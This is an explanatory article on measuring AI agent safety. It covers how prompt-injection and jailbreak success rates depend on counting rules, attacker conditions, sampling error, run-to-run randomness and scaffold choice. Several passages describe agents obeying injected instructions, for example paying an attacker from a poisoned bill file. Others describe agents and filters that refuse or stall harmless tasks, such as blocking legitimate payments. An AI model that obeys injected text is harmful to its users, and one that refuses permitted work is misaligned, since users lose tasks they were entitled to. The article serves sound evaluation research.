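# How Fragile Agent Safety Percentages Are Under Small Adversarial Shifts

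## What an agent's protection rate counts

AI agents are language models that use tools to read email, edit files, browse the web, run code and make payments. Much of what they read comes from strangers, some of whom will try to steer them, so developers attack their own agents before release and count how often the attacks work. The result is usually one percentage. If attacks succeed in 3 of 100 test cases, the agent has an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% and a protection rate of 97%. Developers publish such figures with new models, and researchers use them to rank models and defences. But the protection rate can drop a long way when the attacker gets one more message, one more try or a slightly better attack.

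### Agents and the attacks on them

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps a record of the work so far. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the name of a function and its arguments, such as a payment function with a recipient and an amount. The scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a step limit.

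Attackers can exploit the results that the scaffold adds to the model's input. A user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Anyone who can write into a web page, an invoice or a shared document can therefore attempt prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction there in the hope that the agent follows it. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to do what its rules forbid. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) list both in *AgentSafeEvo* among six kinds of attack on agents, along with misinformation and instructions planted in tool descriptions.

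A model's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 1% of harmful chat requests that came with a user's jailbreak, while attacks using injected instructions succeeded 33% of the time.

Each attack in a test counts as one entry in an agent's protection rate. For example, a user asks a banking agent to pay the December bill, which is stored in a file. An attacker has inserted text into that file telling the agent to send money to the attacker's account. The agent calls its file-reading tool, which returns both the bill and the attacker's instruction. The agent might pay only the bill, pay both the bill and the attacker, or stop and do nothing. A program then checks the simulated bank's transactions. If it finds the transfer the attacker wanted, it counts the attack as successful.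 Otherwise it credits the agent with protection, whether the agent paid the bill or did nothing.

### Inside AgentDojo

The bill and the attacker's account come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals spread across four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal from the same environment, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 scenarios, and the four environments together make 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to over 900 scenarios.

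The attackers' goals differ in difficulty, taking anywhere from one step to twenty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page lists one attacker who wants a single file deleted and another who wants all unread mail forwarded and then erased, with a ransom note left in the inbox.

Each user task and each attacker goal comes with its own small checking program, which compares the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred code to a language model as judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. The checks yield three scores:

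- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present.
- Utility under attack is the share of scenarios in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- Targeted ASR is the share of scenarios in which the attacker's goal comes about.

In 2024, even GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed only 69% of the benchmark's tasks when not under attack, and it carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of scenarios. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints these original results.

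Some leading models tested in 2026 score close to zero on the same kind of test, but progress is uneven. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) ran seven fixed attacks against ten models on 130 AgentDojo scenarios and counted a scenario as lost if any of the seven succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 lost none and GPT-5.5 lost 0.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 83.1%. A low loss rate against fixed attacks is also weak evidence that a model will resist attackers who revise their attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.5% of scenarios to the seven fixed attacks, but 97.6% of a banking subset to the pooled attacks that adaptive attackers found.

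### Three choices that fix the probability

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate the way a statistician treats a survival rate in a drug trial. The trial's percentage describes the patients who took part, but its purpose is to estimate a probability for a wider population. In the same way, an ASR on a few hundred scenarios estimates a probability of attack success beyond them. They work this out for jailbreaks, and it carries over to prompt injection with little change. In simplified form the probability is

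α = Pr[ s(run, goal) = 1 ], with the goal drawn from D and the attacker working under C.

Here s is the success criterion, the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. D is the distribution of attack goals, which fixes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. C is the set of conditions on the attacker: what they know, what they can access and how many tries they get. A protection rate estimates 1 − α. Running more scenarios makes that estimate more accurate, but two tests that differ in s, D or C have different α's, so more data can't make their protection rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

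If an agent tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong, AgentDojo's own check records a failed attack because the attacker received nothing. Zhang and colleagues also scored their tests under a relaxed criterion, which counts attempted harmful tool calls even when their details are wrong or missing. Under this criterion, GPT-5.4 mini's attack success rate rose from 29.2% to 32.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 90.0% to 95.4%. The strict criterion estimates how often the attacker gets the intended result, while the relaxed one comes closer to measuring how often the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

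Changing the attacker's goal can shift the rate far more. AgentDojo's standard goals are usually unrelated to the user's request. For example, the user wants a recurring payment set up, and the attacker wants the password changed. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, generated goals that stay close to the task, such as the same payment a day late, or for 51 instead of 50. With three tries per case, the new goals succeeded more often than the unrelated ones against all seven models they tested, both on agent tasks and on language tasks such as answering a question from a document. On the language tasks, asking for a wrong answer instead of an unrelated one raised the ASR by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Even Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, went from 3.2% to 36.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the injected instruction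 necessarily changes along with the goal, and because on the agent tasks Gong and colleagues checked most of the new goals by matching tool calls, but checked the old ones with the benchmark's own security checks. A payment that goes out a day late is also a smaller harm than a stolen account. Still, Meta-SecAlign-70B's 3.2% was a fair estimate only for the unrelated goals and greatly understated its ASR when the attacker wanted a wrong answer.

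The mix of tasks also affects the ASR within a single benchmark. In the 2024 results, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack scenarios but never achieved one travel goal that required two unrelated malicious actions. With more Slack tasks and fewer travel tasks, the same model would have had a higher ASR. A test's goals may also fail to represent the harm it is supposed to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests in the "political activities" category of one jailbreak study and judged that one would clearly break the provider's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

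Small changes in the attack conditions can greatly change the protection rate, as a 2024 experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues shows. Their injected message addressed the agent on behalf of the user. With no names in it, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of scenarios. The success rate was 47.7% when the attacker knew the names of both the user and the model, and 23.2% when the attacker guessed the user's name wrong. The agent, the goals and the success check were the same throughout, so a developer can report a protection rate of 77% for this agent by assuming an attacker who gets the user's name wrong, or 52% by assuming one who knows both names.

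An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the counting rule. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) lists an AgentDojo attack success rate of 0.05 for one version of the model and 0.01 for the other. The Grok 4.20 card, published five months later, lists 0.33. The newer model may be much easier to hijack, or xAI may have switched to a stronger attack or a different way of counting. Outsiders cannot tell, because the newer card names the benchmark but neither the attack nor the counting rule.

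### Counting rules

Attackers often get several tries at the same goal, so evaluators need a counting rule that defines what counts as one case and what counts as one success. The table shows an invented test in which an attacker tries each of ten scenarios three times, with a fresh session of the agent for every attempt. "Yes" means the attempt succeeded.

| Scenario | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Per attempt | Per scenario, first attempt only | Any success within 2 attempts | Any success within 3 attempts |
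|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
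| 10 | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | | | | 7/30 = 23% | 2/10 = 20% | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Protection rate | | | | 77% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The same thirty runs give protection rates from 60% to 80%, and some of that spread is noise. If every attempt is the same attack against a fresh session, the per-attempt and first-attempt columns estimate the same probability, and the gap between 23% and 20% is luck. The last two columns instead estimate the probability that an attacker with two or three tries gets through at least once, which can only grow with more tries.

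Published comparisons have mixed the two kinds of count. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize one from the early jailbreak literature, in which a new attack method scored 89% on the 2023 model Llama 2 and an established method scored 31%. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising, which amounts to counting a success if any of them was harmful. The established method generated only one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

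Even "any success within k attempts" has no settled meaning among researchers who would all describe their results as attack success rates. Zhang and colleagues count one user task paired with one attacker goal as a case, and their seven tries are seven differently built attacks on that pair. Gong and colleagues count a place in a task where the agent reads outside content as a case, and on AgentDojo's standard goals the three tries there may pursue three different goals. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), the attacker pursues one goal for up to fifteen tries, learns from each failure and stops at the first success.

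### Small adversarial shifts

A small adversarial shift is a limited change to the conditions C that favours the attacker, while the agent, the success criterion and the goals stay the same. The protection rate is fragile if a small change in C lowers it by a large amount. In the invented test, a second attempt lowers the protection rate by ten points, and a third lowers it by ten more.

The shift can take three forms. The attacker may get one more turn, which is another message in a conversation the agent remembers. They may get one more attempt, which is a fresh session where the agent has no memory of the last one. Or they may use a harder attack, with better messages but no more of them.

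Turns and attempts differ as measures because the agent's memory can affect whether an attack succeeds. Jain and colleagues ran an attacker model on three scenarios. It won 31 of 54 contests against agents that started afresh each time, but 17 of 54 against agents that remembered the earlier exchanges, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. Remembering a suspicious message may help an agent recognise the next one. Three scenarios and one attacker model are weak evidence for the size of the gap, and an attacker who builds up trust over a conversation could benefit from the agent's memory.

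It is more difficult to distinguish a harder attack from an extra attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four phrasings of the injected message against GPT-4o, then gave the attacker whichever one worked best in each scenario, which raised the success rate by another 10%. An attacker who tried all four in turn, without knowing which would work best, would have done exactly as well if a scenario counted as a success when any attempt worked.

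### Why the rate needs a second number

An agent that refuses every request has a protection rate of 100% because it never carries out an attacker's goal, but it is useless. The textbook chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* compares the problem to a medical test, which has to clear healthy people as well as catch sick ones. Similarly, a fair test of robustness has to include harmless tasks so that needless refusals show up.

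Agents can also look safe because they are incompetent. In the 2024 AgentDojo results, the model Command R+ had an attack success rate of about 1%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but it completed only a quarter of the user tasks when there was no attack. Stealing money through a banking agent takes several correct tool calls, and a model that cannot make them for its user will often fail to make them for an attacker.

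With today's models, the problem comes mostly from added defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter that screens what the agent reads. Without the filter, the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The filter reduced that to zero, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all 20 banking attacks without added defences. A strict list of approved actions could not improve on that, but it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee and cut harmless-task success from 100% to 80%. Twenty scenarios is a small sample, but it is clear enough how such a list can block legitimate actions.

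Ranking defences by protection rate alone can lead to choosing the wrong one. In *CT0* (2026), attacks on an unguarded agent succeeded in 16 of 64 runs. A fixed pattern filter stopped every attack, but the agent finished the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without the filter. A learned guard let two attacks through but barely affected harmless work, with the agent completing 22 of 32 tasks, compared with 23 without it. The filter has the higher protection rate, at 100% compared with 97%, but most users would be better off with the guard.

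A protection rate can count inaction as protection even when the agent has no defence. When Zhang and colleagues first ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with AgentDojo's default prompt, the attack success rate was zero. The runs showed that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. When they told the agent in the prompt that it had enough information to act, the fixed attacks succeeded in 1.5% of scenarios, so the original zero was partly due to hesitation.

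AgentDojo's utility under attack handles this well because it counts a scenario only if the agent does the user's task and none of the attacker's. Wang and colleagues use the same idea to train agents. Each run gains a point if the agent stays safe and loses one if it doesn't, then gains or loses another depending on whether the agent completes the legitimate part of the task. An agent that completes the task and ignores the attacker scores 2. An agent that abandons the whole task in response to the attack scores 0, as does one that completes the task but also obeys the attacker. Refusing counts as completing the task only when the entire request is harmful.

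## Sampling error and variation between runs

If an agent resists 95 of 100 attacks, a second test with the same kind of attack would probably give a slightly different protection rate by chance. The evaluator uses only some of the scenarios they could have written, and another hundred might be easier or harder. The agent also acts partly at random, so it may resist an attack in one run and fall for it in the next.

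Suppose agent A always falls for the same five of the 100 attacks and never for the other 95, while agent B has a 5% chance of falling for each one. Both score 95% on average. If the evaluator repeats the test with the same attacks, A scores exactly 95% again, and B usually scores between 91% and 99%. If 5% of all such attacks beat A, both scores can vary by about the same amount when the evaluator uses 100 new attacks.

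### An interval for one run

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a score. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. The simplest version is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate over n scenarios and the square root is the standard error. This works badly near 0% and 100%, where many safety scores lie. If an agent resists 100 of 100 attacks, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though the test can't rule out a lower true rate.

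The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate q instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every q for which

|p̂ − q| ≤ z·√( q(1 − q)/n ), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

Solving for q gives the two ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 95 of 100, the centre is (0.95 + 0.0192)/1.0384 = 0.933 and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0239/1.0384 = 0.045, so the interval runs from about 88.8% to 97.8%. It extends further below 95% than above because the true rate has more room to be lower than higher.

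The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the true protection rate is q, the chance of resisting exactly k of n attacks is C(n,k)·qᵏ·(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of n. For an observed score of x, the interval's lower end L is the rate at which a score of x or higher would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper end U is the rate at which a score of x or lower would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

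Σ (k from x to n) C(n,k)·Lᵏ·(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Σ (k from 0 to x) C(n,k)·Uᵏ·(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

For 95 of 100, this method gives 88.7% to 98.4%. The interval is slightly wide because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. The choice between the two methods matters much less here than the size of the test.

On 100 scenarios, a five-point lead can easily be due to chance. An agent that resists 90 attacks has a Wilson interval of 82.6% to 94.5%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for an agent that resists 95. Two equally good agents, each with a true rate of about 92.5%, would still differ by five points or more roughly one time in five.

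Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many scenarios. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a new model that has halved its predecessor's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that improvement requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. Testing with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a 22.6% chance of detecting it.

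### Scenarios built from one template

These formulas treat each scenario as independent evidence, but evaluators often write a few templates and fill them in many ways, changing the bank's name or the payment amount. An agent that falls for one version will often fall for the others, so the tenth version adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for families of m scenarios whose outcomes have correlation ρ. Dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's examples, even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25, where the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal one. If the 100 scenarios in the earlier example came from ten templates with ρ = 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 53 independent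 scenarios, and the interval around 95% would widen to roughly 85% to 98%. This interval is approximate because the binomial formulas assume a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

Many AgentDojo scenarios share a user task or an attacker goal. Each of the nine attacker goals in the banking suite appears in 16 of the suite's 144 scenarios. An agent that always carries out one of these goals and never the others has an attack success rate of 11%, but with a different set of nine goals its rate might have been zero. A design effect that accounts only for shared goals or only for shared user tasks will usually be too small.

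The failure rate also depends on whether a report counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic gave it 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had a response worse than a fixed refusal. Four of 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give the number of the 1,640 that were worse than the refusal.

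### A perfect score

When an agent resists every attack, its observed attack success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

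If an agent resists all n attacks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true attack success rate p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. An agent that resists 100 of 100 attacks could therefore have a true attack success rate as high as about 3%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson formula uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which changes the 3 to 3.7, so reports should state which version they use.

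The rule applies to several results from the previous section. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 lost none of 130 AgentDojo scenarios and GPT-5.5 lost one. Even if the scenarios were fully independent, Opus 4.7's true loss rate could be as high as 2.3%, three times the rate observed for GPT-5.5, so the test cannot rank the two models. In *aiAuthZ*, two models resisted all 20 banking attacks, but their true loss rates could still be as high as 14%.

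Kaur applies the same reasoning to public safety benchmarks. Zero harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts is still consistent with a harm rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur also calculates the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes a test without failing once. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would pass all 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. The table gives Kaur's results for other test sizes.

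| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

These are the chances that a flawed model passes. The chance that a passing model is flawed also depends on how common flawed models are, which the test doesn't measure.

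Kaur concludes that benchmarks work for common failures but are far too small for rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. A run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

The evidence needed also depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure if the unsafe model would fail 1% of the time, and 92,097 if it would fail 1 time in 10,000. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

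### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid needing such large samples, each with its own assumptions. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make a rare failure common, measure its rate and extrapolate back to the original rate. They compare the probabilities a model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) before and after training meant to suppress the failure. They then reverse the change between the two versions and continue past the model's original state until it fails often. From about 1,000 labelled responses at that point, they estimate the failure rate and how steeply it is changing, then follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the rare rate.

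Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues found by direct counting, at failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. The worst estimate was about eight times too low. The method assumes the line stays straight between the point of measurement and the model of interest. It also needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. The evidence so far comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

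*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the probability of a harmful response, rather than an estimate. A model writes one token at a time, so its possible responses to a prompt form a tree, and its token probabilities give the probability of each branch. The algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful branches the search misses would only add to the total. The method requires access to token probabilities and a judge that can tell when an unfinished response will be harmful whatever comes next. In the paper's experiments, the guaranteed minimum was mostly below one in a million, on budgets where ordinary sampling usually found no harmful responses. A minimum above zero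 proves that the model can produce a harmful response, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the probability.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses a prompt takes to produce the first unsafe one. Many prompts produce none before the budget runs out, much as some patients outlive a clinical trial, so the method uses survival analysis. It predicts a number of responses for each new prompt, calibrated so that, for example, about 90% of prompts stay safe for at least that many responses. Responses to the same prompt may depend on one another, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, and the evaluator may not adjust a prompt's budget after seeing its responses. An attacker who searches for the worst prompts violates the assumption of independent draws.

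### Running the same test again

Most published scores come from a single run, so readers can't see how much the agent's own randomness contributed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides good evidence on this from coding. It tested agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software problems in which automated tests check the solutions. The study used three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one.

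Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at zero. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token has the highest probability, and every later token depends on the ones before it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's first 93 tokens were identical. It then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the second run solved the task. Runs of an agent under attack could diverge in the same way, since an early choice may determine whether the agent opens the file containing the injected instruction.

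Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that, with typical variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement requires nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement requires 36. Safety scores near 100% can't vary as much. At an average protection rate of 95%, the standard deviation between runs on 500 independent scenarios can't exceed about one point. But one point is a fifth of the 5% attack success rate, which is enough to distort a claim that a new model has reduced successful attacks by a quarter.

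Refusals of harmful requests also vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models from 2024 and 2025, without any tools. Each model answered every prompt twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another language model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B (2024), a single answer matched the majority label of all twenty answers 92.5% of the time. Among the five answers at each temperature, agreement with the majority label fell from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at the highest temperature.

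Part of the disagreement is between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling model also added a little noise. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, while requests about self-harm were almost completely stable. The majority label is also a lenient standard for safety, because a model that refuses 19 times and complies once counts as having refused, even though an attacker who can repeat a request 20 times needs it to comply only once.

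A single run gives a much better estimate of a model's overall refusal rate than of which prompts it will refuse. Some prompts look safer in a single run than they are and others look less safe, but many of these errors cancel in the average. An error rate of 7.5% on individual prompts therefore puts the overall score off by less than 7.5 points.

### More runs or more scenarios

Repeated runs reduce only one of the two kinds of chance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate them with a standard result from probability theory. Suppose a test has M independent scenarios and the agent runs each of them N times. Then

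variance of the average score = τ²/M + σ²/(M·N)

Here τ² is the variance in the agent's true chance of success between scenarios, and σ² is the average variance within a scenario, which comes from the agent acting differently on each run. σ² is zero for agent A, which always does the same thing in a given scenario, and τ² is zero for agent B, because every attack has the same chance of beating it. Testing more scenarios shrinks both terms, while doing more runs per scenario shrinks only the second.

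With one run per scenario, the two terms add up to the ordinary binomial variance, so the Wilson interval of 88.8% to 97.8% covers both kinds of chance. The interval is the same for A and B. The coding results show how the variance can split between the two terms. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The binomial formula for 500 tasks gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so about half of it came from the agent's behaviour and half from the choice of tasks.

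A common mistake is to treat repeated runs of the same task as if they were separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks with 20 runs each, with true success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 runs as independent didn't change the average score of 48.25%, but it gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3. More runs of the same tasks would have kept reducing the incorrect figure, but the correct one would have stayed above 6 points because there were still only 20 tasks.

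An evaluator could make the same mistake with the test of 100 attacks. If they run it ten times and the agent resists 950 of 1,000 attempts, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 93.5% to 96.2%. That interval is correct for agent B. For agent A, the extra 900 attempts only repeat the first 100 results, so the interval should still be 88.8% to 97.8%. The evaluator can tell the two agents apart by checking whether the same scenarios fail each time.

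The number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Enough runs can measure how well an agent does on this exact set of scenarios as precisely as anyone likes, and it is in this sense that nine runs can detect a two-point improvement on SWE-Bench-Verified. To estimate how the agent would do on other scenarios of the same kind, new scenarios are more useful than repeats. For a fixed total number of runs, the formula gives the lowest variance when every run uses a different scenario. Repeats make sense when new scenarios take a lot of work to write, or when the evaluator wants to know how consistent the agent is. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

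### When the attacks change

All these intervals describe how results would vary if the evaluator drew fresh scenarios from the same distribution of attacks and ran the same agent again. They don't account for an attacker who changes that distribution. Kaur shows formally that a clean result on prompts from one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption links the two. The agent's failures may all lie in a region that the test almost never samples but that an attacker would target every time.

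Messages are also not independent trials when the attacker learns from each failure. If a tester sends 100 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different tester or random seed and carries nothing over. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so its upper limit of 3% after 100 failures doesn't apply to these messages.

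Sampling error cannot explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 did so much worse against adaptive attackers than against fixed attacks in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The model lost to the fixed attacks in 2 of 130 scenarios, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.4% to 5.4%. Its loss rate against adaptive attackers on the banking subset was 97.6%, far above that range.

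## How scaffold, question format and judge move the score

An evaluator testing an agent must choose a scaffold, a question format and a judge. Another evaluator could reasonably choose differently and get a different protection rate for the same model. Confidence intervals do not account for these differences.

### Dividing up the variance

Exams have the same problem. A student's essay mark depends on the student, but also on the question and the examiner. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, calls each such condition of testing a facet. For AI agents, the facets include the scaffold, the question format, the judge and the set of tasks. If only the scaffold varies, the theory splits each score into four parts:

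score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average across scaffolds lies above or below the average for all models. The scaffold effect is how much a scaffold raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction is what remains, such as one model doing unusually well in one scaffold. Unless the evaluator repeats each test, the interaction also includes the variation between runs.

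Each part has a variance across models and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, G, is the model's share of the variance that can affect a ranking:

G = σ²(model) / [ σ²(model) + σ²(interaction)/n ]

Here n is the number of scaffolds the evaluator averages over. The scaffold effect drops out because it moves every model by the same amount. A G near 1 means other scaffolds of the same kind would rank the models similarly, and a G near 0 means the ranking mostly reflects the choice of scaffold.

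Suppose the average protection rate is 90%, and the model, scaffold and interaction effects have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4 points. Model A is 2 points better than average and model B is 2 points worse, but each model suits a different scaffold:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 99% | 90 + 2 − 3 − 4 = 85% | 92% |
| Model B | 90 − 2 + 3 − 4 = 87% | 90 − 2 − 3 + 4 = 89% | 88% |

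Model A wins by 12 points in the first scaffold and loses by 4 in the second, so it is better by 4 points on average. A test with one scaffold therefore has G = 2²/(2² + 4²) = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. The example has no sampling error, so adding a thousand scenarios would not raise G.

The scaffold effect matters when the absolute score matters, for example when a developer promises a protection rate above 95%. The dependability coefficient, a stricter version of G, therefore includes this effect. Here the coefficient is 4/(4 + 9 + 16) = 0.14.

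Once evaluators have estimated the variances, they can do a decision study to predict how reliable a different test would be before running it. In the example, averaging over four scaffolds would raise G to 4/(4 + 16/4) = 0.5, and reaching 0.8 would take sixteen.

Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* reports the variances needed to calculate G. Ho scored how safely four models carried out penetration tests, which are break-ins done with the owner's permission to find a system's weaknesses. Each model spent up to thirty minutes on a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. The model variance was 0.0459 and the interaction variance was 0.0136, so with two scenarios G = 0.0459/(0.0459 + 0.0136/2) = 0.87. By the same formula, G would be 0.77 with one scenario and 0.94 with five.

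These predictions are only as reliable as the variance estimates, which come from eight scores. Assuming normally distributed effects, as is usual, the 95% interval around 0.87 runs from 0 to 0.99. Ho therefore does not treat the results as a ranking.

A high and precise G would not show that the test measures safety. The two models with the best safety scores, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 235B, found only one and two of the 21 known weaknesses, respectively. They may have caused no trouble because they achieved so little, and more scenarios could confirm their higher scores very reliably without ruling out that explanation.

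### Scaffolds and question formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much these choices matter for six leading models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. It used four benchmarks, none of which measures resistance to attack. They cover social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), truthfulness and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests).

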